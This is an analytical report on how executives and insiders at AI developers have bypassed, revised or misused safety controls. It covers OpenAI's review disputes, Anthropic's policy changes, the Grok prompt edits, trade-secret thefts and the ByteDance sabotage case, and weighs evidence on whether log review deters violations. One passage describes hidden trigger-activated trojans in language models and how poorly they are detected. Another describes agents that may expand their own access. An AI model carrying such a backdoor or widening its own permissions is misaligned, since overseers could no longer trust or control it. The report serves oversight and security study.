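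Microsoft also released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the review board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing OpenAI for much more powerful AI, described the incident in court. She said that this model did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, 2026).

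The India test circumvented the joint review, assuming the review bound Microsoft too. But Campbell attributed the deployment to Microsoft, and the directors complained that Altman hadn't told them about it, not that he had ordered anyone to skip the review.

Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the directors' main way of overseeing the company was through the information they received, and that they no longer trusted it. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Releasing a product without telling the directors is a breach only if a rule required the company to tell them, but the ChatGPT release helps explain why they took the other incidents so seriously.

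### The claim that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo

The most serious allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati was then the chief technology officer. In a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the review board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

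*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) describes how Murati reached that conclusion. After speaking to Altman, she checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. She found "misalignment" between their accounts, which she confirmed were "not the same thing".

Murati is a good witness to what Altman and Kwon each told her, but a weaker one to what Kwon had told Altman, unless she was present when they spoke. Altman might have misunderstood a qualified answer, or repeated only the convenient part of it. Her testimony is therefore strong evidence that Altman's statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew it.

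Other witnesses seem to corroborate Murati's account, but they mostly relied on her. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent three fellow directors a 52-page memo about Altman. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he confirmed that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon about it. He also didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

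McCauley testified that the directors saw screenshots of the claim about the legal department. She was one of the three who received Sutskever's memo, so these were probably Murati's screenshots too. Three people's testimony on this point may therefore depend entirely on Murati's account and the messages she kept.

Murati has since founded a rival AI company, which gives her a possible reason to damage Altman. But she was the first person to sign the employees' letter supporting him after the directors fired him in 2023, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and that she called her criticisms "completely management related". She probably would have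 described them differently if she were trying to portray Altman as a danger to the public.

### Whether the model was reviewed

Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the review board. Her testimony is the best available evidence because she was directly involved, unlike the people who gave the other accounts.

McCauley confirmed two separate incidents in the part of her deposition that Heath (2026) quotes in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*: the test of GPT-4 in India and the false claim about the legal department, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* describes the claim as concerning GPT-4 Turbo's launch in India, which makes it sound as though OpenAI used the claim to skip the review there. Piedmont Exedra reports that Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.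 Molo's contention isn't evidence, because he was asking an expert witness, David Schizer, to assume facts that Molo hoped to prove.

The review board therefore very probably did review GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's account doesn't establish how thorough the review was or what it found. The board's minutes would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

If Altman knew that the legal department hadn't advised that the rule didn't apply, he was attempting management override, because he was using his authority to stop a control from operating. If he believed what he said, he was mistaken about the rule's scope. Neither case was an exception, because advice that a rule doesn't apply isn't permission to depart from it.

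The attempt, if it was one, failed because Murati checked Altman's claim with Kwon, the general counsel. She was senior enough to do that and to send the model for review anyway. The safeguard depended on someone checking the claim, but most employees would have had no reason to doubt it, and an engineer preparing the release might reasonably have taken Altman's word.

Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed Molo's version of the facts, including the missing review. But his reasoning also applies to an attempt, because directors who learn only about the models that caused harm can't tell whether the reviews are working.

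### The firing and the trial

The directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. In her deposition, McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the decision. Three concerned safety reviews: the GPT-4 enhancements, the test in India and the claim about GPT-4 Turbo. The others were Altman's stalling on adding an AI safety expert to the board, his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release, and a false claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.

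Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Toner partly blamed Murati for the collapse of the directors' position, because Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but wouldn't tell her own team that she had. Murati thought the directors hadn't followed a process people could trust. Both views could be right. Even Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, testified that the process was "rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

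New directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety had not led to the firing. That is hard to reconcile with McCauley's later testimony, although both could be true if the directors objected more to being misled than to the risks of the particular models. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that she was concerned the public had never learned what really happened. She now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

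In the trial testimony described here, Altman defended his honesty in general terms but did not address what Kwon told him. Under cross-examination, he said he believed he was trustworthy. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

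Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, showed through her questions that much of Sutskever's memo was second-hand. In her closing argument, she said that every other important witness and all the documents corroborated Altman. That claim is too strong, given Murati's testimony. The defence also got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

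The jury considered two claims by Musk, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued, among other things, that he had sued too late. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury's findings would not bind the judge, who would make the final decision. Jurors could accept or reject either claim without deciding whether Altman had lied to Murati, so a verdict on those claims can't show whether he did.

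### Anthropic narrows its security standard

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed which attackers its ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard is the security part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of protections that the company's policy tied to thresholds such as the one on biological weapons.

| | Insiders the standard did not have to stop |
|---|---|
| Before 14 May 2025 | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
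| From 14 May 2025 | "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" |

After the change, an insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state fell outside the standard. Previously, only an insider who was both did. Anthropic called this a "minor revision". How minor it was depends on who counts as sophisticated. The policy applied the word to anyone with access to "systems that process model weights", regardless of skill, which could include a large share of an AI developer's technical staff.

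Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to it. The company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, publicly criticised the change the next day. He argued that outside criminals often get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company that isn't protected against its own staff may not be well protected against criminals. Employees also lose a simple way to judge security for themselves. An engineer can work out how easily she could steal the weights, but she can infer little about compliance from this if the standard no longer covers people like her.

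Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to the risk of amateurs making weapons with a model's help, one of the dangers the standard addressed. It also said that the risks from models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, another of those dangers, don't depend on theft.

The first argument is plausible, because an amateur who wants to make a weapon is unlikely to have an accomplice at an AI company. Greenblatt replied that people might steal a valuable model for other reasons, and it could then spread widely. He found the second argument much weaker. A model that can automate research could speed up AI development for whoever stole it, including a less careful competitor. The standard also had to suffice until models reached the next threshold, and by then they might be far more capable than Opus 4.

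Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic might have breached the old wording before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security met only the weaker standard, it broke its own rule for at least a few days.

Greenblatt offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or it might have made its decision about Opus 4 only after the revision, no more than eight days before release. The dates are therefore fairly weak evidence that Anthropic breached the old standard before revising it, though the revision itself is proved. Greenblatt also gave Anthropic credit for publishing and explaining its changes, and thought that most other developers had made worse security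 commitments.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

The February 2026 rewrite made a more fundamental change by removing Anthropic's original commitment to pause if it lacked adequate protections, whatever its competitors did. But even before the rewrite, the policy let the company loosen its requirements in some circumstances if other developers went ahead with weaker precautions.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also thought that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. In place of the commitment, it promised detailed public safety goals and the regular risk reports.

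The argument is stronger if competitors would carry on even if Anthropic paused, and if Anthropic is more careful than they are. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge whether it is more careful, and any developer could say the same about itself. If they all did, none would pause, even if every one of them would prefer that they all paused.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It had always had that freedom, and the clarification doesn't replace the rule the company removed. A chief executive who continued without adequate protections would have violated the old policy, and an employee could have reported it. Deciding not to pause doesn't in itself violate the new policy, so an employee would have to argue that the decision was unwise.

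### Unauthorised changes to Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok follows a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that xAI writes and users don't normally see. Changing the prompt takes a few seconds and affects every conversation that uses it.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, that Musk had not been involved, and that the company had reversed it.

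A more serious incident followed on 14 May 2025, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic and violated internal policies, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for such changes.

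xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, set up round-the-clock monitoring, and add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review. The last promise implies that at least one person had previously been able to change it without review. The rules required review, but no technical barrier was strong enough to stop someone who ignored them.

xAI didn't name the person responsible for the May change or give their rank. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, which led some observers to suspect him, but no public evidence shows that he made or ordered the change. "Unauthorized" is also a difficult word to interpret at a company with such a dominant owner. If an engineer had acted alone, it would be a case of a privileged insider misusing access. If a senior person had told the engineer to skip the review, it would be management override, and the company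 could still truthfully say that nobody had followed the approval process.

Approved changes can also have bad results. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after an update to the instructions that governed its replies on X. xAI apologised and blamed the update, but did not call it unauthorised.

### How the cases classify

| Act | Classification | Strength of evidence |
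|---|---|---|
| Altman's statement that reviewers had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | A false report to directors, with no bypass established | Reported. McCauley swore that the statement contributed to his firing |
| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Circumvention by Microsoft | Sworn |
| Altman's statement that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review | Attempted override if he knew it was false, otherwise a mistake | Sworn as to what he said. His knowledge is inferred |
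| Anthropic's security change, May 2025 | Revision | Proved. Any earlier breach is inferred |
| Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause, February 2026 | Revision | Proved |
| Changes to Grok's instructions, February and May 2025 | Circumvention, or override if a senior person ordered it | xAI's own statements. Who made the May change is unknown |

The revisions are the best-documented cases because Anthropic published them. A developer that kept its policies vague, or changed them without telling anyone, wouldn't appear in the table, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic weakens its safeguards more often than its competitors do.

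None of the six acts is a recorded exception. Companies have little reason to publicise exceptions, so there may be many that outsiders never hear about. But in several of these cases an exception was the obvious alternative. Microsoft could have asked the review board for permission to run a small test in India before the full review. The board might well have agreed, since Campbell thought the model posed no huge risk.

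### Public revision or quiet breach

People can object to a public revision, which is one clear advantage it has over a quiet breach. Greenblatt could criticise Anthropic's security change within days because the company had published the new wording with the differences marked. If Anthropic had kept the old wording and quietly failed to meet it, customers, regulators and its own staff would still have believed the weights had the promised protection.

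Revising a safeguard is more honest than breaching it, but it can easily do more damage, because a breach leaves the rule in force. Murati could insist on a review of GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI still required one. If Altman had instead persuaded the company to exempt updated versions of existing models, he would have acted openly and within the rules, and she would have had no requirement to point to. The exemption would also have covered every later update.

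The timing of a rule change matters a great deal. A company commits to a safeguard in advance so that it can be held to it later, when complying has become difficult. A leader who rewrites a rule just before it takes effect avoids its constraints without technically breaking it. Anthropic's security change looked suspicious for this reason, whatever its merits. The same footnote would have attracted much less suspicion if it had been published six months before Opus 4.

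A company could deal with this by announcing any weakening of a safeguard well before it takes effect, or by applying it only to models whose training hasn't begun, though a bad rule would then stay in force longer. If a model were ready in the meantime, the company could publish an exception for that model alone, stating which protection was missing, why the company was going ahead, and when the exception would end. An exception for Opus 4 would have told the public as much as the revision did, and it would have expired. But it would have suited Anthropic only if the company meant to restore the old standard. Anthropic said theft mattered little for these particular dangers, and if it believed that, a permanent change was more candid.

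When Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had run model tests late, it listed three other ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had changed its tests of how well models work autonomously, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The tests in one area weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for.

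Anthropic then changed the policy to address three of the four shortfalls, and described each shortfall alongside the change. It said, for instance, that the three-day delay had allowed better testing, and that a six-month interval would avoid rushed work. Readers could therefore judge whether the six-month interval was better or only easier to meet.

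## Cases of staff and contractors misusing access at AI developers

An engineer can't rewrite a safeguard and usually can't order anyone to switch it off, but she may have direct access to source code, chip designs or a model's weights, which many executives lack. The best-documented cases of staff misusing such access are thefts, because companies and prosecutors take alleged thieves to court and most court papers are public. An indictment or complaint gives only one side's allegations, though, and a guilty verdict doesn't confirm every detail in them.

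### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google restricted confidential documents about the data centres' chips and software to staff who needed them, and Ding's job gave him authorised access. His employment agreement required him to keep this information "in strict confidence" and barred him from outside business that competed with Google's.

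Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. In June 2022 the head of a Chinese start-up wrote to him about a job as its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China that winter and met investors there on the start-up's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in China. He did not tell Google about either company.

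Google had more safeguards than most employers. It logged file transfers, ran a system to detect data leaving its network, and used software and analysts to look for suspicious activity. Prosecutors say these measures did not expose Ding until December 2023, when Google noticed him uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy.

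He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. Google suspended his network access and searched his past activity only after learning this. It found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

Google's logs contained evidence of the uploads the whole time. The December alert was a good reason to search them, but Google seems to have accepted his explanation until it heard about the conference.

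In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)* (2026) reports. His lawyers had argued that he copied personal notes to help him remember his work. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone.

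In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Ding's theft convictions stand, but he is appealing.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, plus two years of supervised release, and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

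### Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped train its chatbot, Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had access to components across all of the company's technology. His contract required him to keep confidential information secret and to return it when he left.

xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and tried to hide that he had done so. Three days later he resigned, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that the copying emerged in routine security reviews after he left. Breached.company's *The 7 Million Betrayal* dates the discovery to 11 August, 17 days after the alleged copying. xAI says that Li then admitted the theft in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present.

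These remain allegations, and a temporary restraining order is not a finding that Li stole anything. In September 2025 his lawyer conceded that the court would issue one, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025).

If xAI's account is right, generous pay did not protect the company. Li had just sold about $7 million of his shares in two sales, and xAI says it arranged the second partly to keep him. He allegedly copied the files on the day the money from that second sale arrived. Becker's idea of reducing offences by raising people's legal income would have failed here, perhaps because the money also made it easier for Li to leave.

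xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging xAI staff to bring secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. As quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026), she wrote that xAI pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for it "at around the same time".

On 15 June she dismissed the revised version and did not allow xAI to amend it again. She concluded that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against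 OpenAI* (2026). The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li copied the files.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

Insiders can also damage a model without taking anything. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in his team's research project. ByteDance said that the interference had not affected its commercial products or its main language models, and that reports of losses above $10 million were greatly exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The October statement didn't explain how the company had caught him or how long that took, and it is an employer's accusation, not a court's finding.

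An insider who made a model misbehave only in rare circumstances would be much harder to catch than one who slowed or spoiled a training run, which would at least give the company a reason to investigate. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on a multi-year US intelligence research programme about such hidden behaviours, which don't show up in normal testing and appear only in response to a particular trigger. The programme developed ways to detect them, but these worked poorly on large language models. Even after finding one, defenders couldn't be certain that they had removed it completely. Unlike theft of a file, which leaves the developer with a working copy, suspected sabotage can leave it unsure which of its models to trust.

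### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence on insider threats into means, motive and opportunity. Means are a person's ability to do serious harm, including any help from the company's internal models. Motive is the inclination to do it. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the company's access controls and monitoring. They consider sabotage of AI research, direct misuse of a model (for instance, to develop a biological weapon) and theft of a model's weights.

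Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a company could in principle rule it out by showing that any one is missing. The paper advises companies to provide evidence on all three anyway, because any single argument may be wrong. For means, a company might test how much its internal model helps with a dangerous task compared with public models. Evidence on motive includes background checks and records of security violations. For opportunity, the company could count the people with each kind of access and hire testers to behave like a malicious insider.

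The three factors look quite different for different people:

| Person | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning researcher in a hurry | Expertise, and an unrestricted model for a safety test | No wish to do harm, but a deadline that makes an approval step costly | Can start work before the approval arrives |
| Thief | Knows which files are valuable | Money, a job at a rival, or pressure from a foreign state | Authorised access, and alerts that nobody follows up |
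| Senior manager with broad access | Can have staff or AI agents do the technical work | Could share either of the motives above | Authority over the people who run the controls |

Better checks at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who had worked at Google for three years before the first alleged upload, or Li, who had been at xAI for 17 months. This fits Martin and Mercer's observation that most known insiders became harmful only after joining. Limiting what staff can copy, and following up when they do copy something, looks more promising.

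The researcher fits less well, because she has no inclination to cause harm. A company taking the definition of motive literally would classify her as safe, even if she left an unrestricted model running where others could reach it. Delaney and colleagues partly allow for this by asking companies to report security violations "whether or not malicious intent was established". It would also help to ask what someone like her gains by skipping a step. If approval takes two days and her test is due tomorrow, the company can expect a violation even from a loyal employee.

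The usual evidence about opportunity can understate what a senior manager is able to do. A company may report truthfully that only 20 people can reach its weights and that it logs every access. But a manager who isn't one of the 20 may be able to give one of them an order, or tell the administrator to stop logging. To measure the manager's opportunity, the company would also have to count the people who can direct those 20.

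### What internal models add

Ding and Li allegedly took information, a kind of theft much older than AI. Neither case was about using an internal model to do harm. Delaney and colleagues argue that internal models increase the danger from insiders because they are both powerful tools and valuable targets for theft or sabotage.

Staff often have access to more capable models than the public does. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. An employee with a grievance could therefore have had a hacking tool that outside criminals couldn't buy. This advantage shrinks once comparable models become public, so Delaney and colleagues want developers to measure how much risk insider access adds beyond that from models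 already available. They also expect the advantage to grow if companies keep their best research models private to avoid helping competitors.

A helpful-only model, one that doesn't refuse harmful requests, makes it easier for an insider to do harm even if it is no more capable than the public version. It also removes a warning sign. An insider who has to trick an ordinary model into helping may fail several times first, and each attempt could appear in the logs. With a helpful-only model, a single harmful request may look much like the work of a colleague who tests for dangerous abilities.

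Anthropic mistakenly gave similar access to about 50,000 outside workers, who could use its models without weapons filters or logging. For nearly a year, the main thing preventing misuse was that the workers didn't want to do harm or didn't realise they could. If one in 10,000 had wanted to do harm, that would have been five people.

AI agents also increase insider risk when they act with the permissions of the employee who uses them. Ding's uploads in 2022 and 2023 averaged about three files a day. An agent with the same access could read a company's documents far faster than any engineer, so an insider would need less time and expertise to find what was valuable. The hurried researcher is also a bigger risk with an agent, because the agent may use permissions she has forgotten she holds. If the log records only her name, investigators can't tell from it whether she or the agent took a particular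 step. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report what their models can change, how much of their code enters production without human review, and whether the models can expand their own access.

### Whether staff and leaders get caught differently

The cases so far suggest that staff are caught through logs and punished, while leaders are found out through colleagues, outsiders or lawsuits and suffer little for it. The table compares the three staff cases with four of the leaders' cases, only one of which comes from an AI developer.

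| Person | Position | What exposed the conduct | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Engineer | Monitoring for the last uploads, news of his start-up for the rest | Prison sentence, under appeal |
| Xuechen Li | Engineer | Security review, as reported | Lawsuit, restraining order and criminal investigation |
| ByteDance intern | Intern | Not disclosed | Dismissal and lawsuit |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Colleagues' messages, then a rival's lawsuit | Dismissal, reversed within days |
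| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary | A journalist in the chat | Critical report that recommended no penalty |
| Head of a Bank of America trading desk | Senior trader | A third party's report to the regulator | Kept his post until he resigned |
| Madhu Gottumukkala | Acting head of an agency | Network sensors, as reported | Reported internal review of possible harm |

The pattern is weaker than it first appears. Only Li's case seems to have begun with routine monitoring and ended with the company finding everything it later alleged. Google learned the full extent of Ding's uploads because of his appearance on stage in Beijing. Sensors also flagged uploads by one of the leaders, Gottumukkala, much as they had flagged Ding's last ones.

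Much of the difference could come from the type of offence rather than from rank. Copying files across a company's network leaves a trace that software can detect. If someone misleads a colleague about what the lawyers said, somebody has to come forward for it to be discovered, whether the person responsible is a chief executive or a junior engineer. A fair comparison would involve people of different ranks who committed the same offence.

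Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project and later became an Uber executive. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His sentence was longer than Ding's, so courts don't always treat senior people more leniently. However, President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, an outcome few junior engineers could expect.

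Companies also influence which cases become public. They have the most reason to sue or call the police when someone leaves for a competitor, as Ding, Li and Levandowski all did in one way or another. An engineer who copies files and stays, or who agrees to leave quietly, may never appear in a court record. As with fraud, the incentive to settle quietly is probably stronger when the person is an executive. The public record probably leaves out many cases among both staff and executives, and there is no good way to tell which group has more missing cases.

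The missing staff cases may include the most serious ones. Judge Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet Google took 19 months to uncover it. A disciplined thief working for a foreign intelligence service would presumably do better and might never be caught. These prosecutions therefore don't show that logs reliably catch staff.

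Still, logs probably work better against staff than against leaders, because most staff can't have the logs switched off or tell the security team to drop an inquiry. A developer could check this in its own disciplinary records by noting each person's rank, what first exposed the conduct and what the company did about it. Delaney and colleagues already want developers to give regulators the total number of people flagged as possible insider risks. Breaking that total down by rank and by how each case was discovered would add little work.

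## Whether reviewing leaders' own logs reduces violations

Logs do little to restrain a leader if everyone who reads them works for her. On-the-record review is meant to fix this by having someone who doesn't report to the leader check her logs and write down a finding, which the company keeps. None of the studies described here tested this on chief executives, so the case for it rests on research about hospital staff, university employees and local officials. Leaders can be left out of workplace research for ordinary reasons. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* describes sending fake scam emails to thousands of staff at an Italian hospital, but not to top management, who knew about the exercise.

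### What the reviewer would do

The review would cover everyone who sets the rules. At the company that banned consumer chatbots, that means the executive with the board paper, the head of security (who can grant exceptions), and the members of the committee that issued the ban.

Each quarter, the reviewer reads a random sample of each person's sessions with AI tools. The reviewer also reads every change to the logging settings and every exemption from a filter, because these are rare and a single one can hide a lot. At an AI developer, the reviewer would also read every request for access to a model's weights. When a session seems to break a rule, the reviewer looks for a recorded exception that covers it and asks the leader to explain.

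The written finding names the leader and gives the period reviewed, how many sessions were read, how they were chosen, any violations and the leader's explanation. The reviewer writes one even if there were no violations, so that a missing finding is noticeable. The leader can add a reply but can't edit the text. The finding then goes to people who can overrule the leader, usually a board committee, though a suitable reader is harder to find when the leader is an AI developer's chief executive.

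Reviewing a leader's logs could deter violations because she expects someone to read them, or discourage further violations because she learns that someone noticed an earlier one. The evidence for the second effect is stronger.

### Telling people that someone noticed

For seven months in 2018, software at a large academic medical centre flagged employees who opened a patient's record without permission and without being part of the team treating the patient. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 flagged medical staff. Of these, 219 were chosen at random to get an email the same night, and the other 225 got no email. The email told them that they had opened a record for no known work reason and that this was a privacy violation.

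Four of the 219 people who got the email (2%) committed another violation during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 who didn't get it (40%). Those 90 committed 326 further violations in total.

The software monitored both groups equally closely, and the only planned difference between them was the email. The trial suggests that collecting logs does little to reduce violations unless someone responds to them. The response can be mild, since the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, although people who got the email may well have expected harsher consequences.

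Of the 326 further violations, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first one, so the email mostly stopped people from going back to a record they had already opened. The result may not apply to a leader who uses a banned chatbot for whatever task is at hand, which is a broader habit. The trial also measured only repeat offences, so it can't show whether the prospect of an email would have prevented a first offence.

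The write-up calls the trial nonrandomised but states that the recipients were randomly selected, and its methods section includes a stray sentence about comparing hospitals' Medicaid costs. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells software for detecting this kind of access. The gap between 2% and 40% is far too large to be due to chance, but a replication by researchers with no commercial interest would be valuable.

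Hospital staff also had few other ways to see a patient's record, short of asking a colleague to open it, whereas the executive can put her board paper into a chatbot on her own phone.

### Expecting to answer for it

In *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, Vance, Lowry and Eggett studied whether people are less willing to break a rule when they expect to answer for it. The 318 participants worked at a private US university and used a system holding records on about 1.54 million people. Each read about a character who looked up information against the rules, then saw four versions of the system's login screen and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to do the same.

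The versions included different combinations of four features: the user's own photo and job details, signs that the system was recording activity, signs that somebody was evaluating it, and a display of colleagues who were logged in. All four made people feel more accountable. On an accountability scale from 3 to 21, the signs of recording added 1.2 points, the signs of evaluation 1.1, the photo and job details 0.8, and the display of colleagues 0.3. For each extra point of accountability, people's stated intention to break the rule tended to be 0.187 lower.

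Vance and colleagues call this a very large effect, but they calculate its size from the largest possible change in accountability. The four features together raised accountability by about 3.4 points. That implies that intention fell by only about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale (3.4 × 0.187), not counting any effect the features had other than through accountability.

The two features closest to a log review were the most effective, which is encouraging. But participants were predicting their own behaviour from a picture of a screen, and nobody reviewed their actions.

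### Audits of officials

Village leaders and mayors resemble chief executives more closely than university record-keepers do, because they run the organisations that auditors examine. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised experiment on more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but in roughly half the villages, the people running the project knew it would be audited.

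Independent engineers estimated what each road had cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the official accounts. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that making an audit certain reduced the share of spending that was missing from 27.7% to 19.2%. This is a substantial improvement, especially since many people considered the auditing agency itself corrupt. But more than two-thirds of the loss continued even though everyone knew an audit was coming.

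Village elites also started hiring more of their relatives, a form of corruption that was harder for auditors to detect. This is displacement, in which a forbidden activity moves from a monitored channel to an unmonitored one. Olken could still tell that the audits had reduced losses on the roads because he used the engineers' estimates rather than the auditors' findings. A trial of log review would need a similar measure from outside the logs. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether leaders had become more honest or more careful to hide their violations.

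Brazil uses a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The sample covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities (IDP, *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*), so only 292 were repeat audits. In the researchers' model, most of the reduction comes from officials' fear of consequences other than losing votes.

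Losses in Indonesia fell by about 31%, much more than the 8% fall in Brazil. The studies measured different things, but the contrast makes sense, because an official who knows that auditors will come has more reason to be careful than one who was audited some years ago and might be selected again. For leaders, this favours a quarterly review over one that might happen someday.

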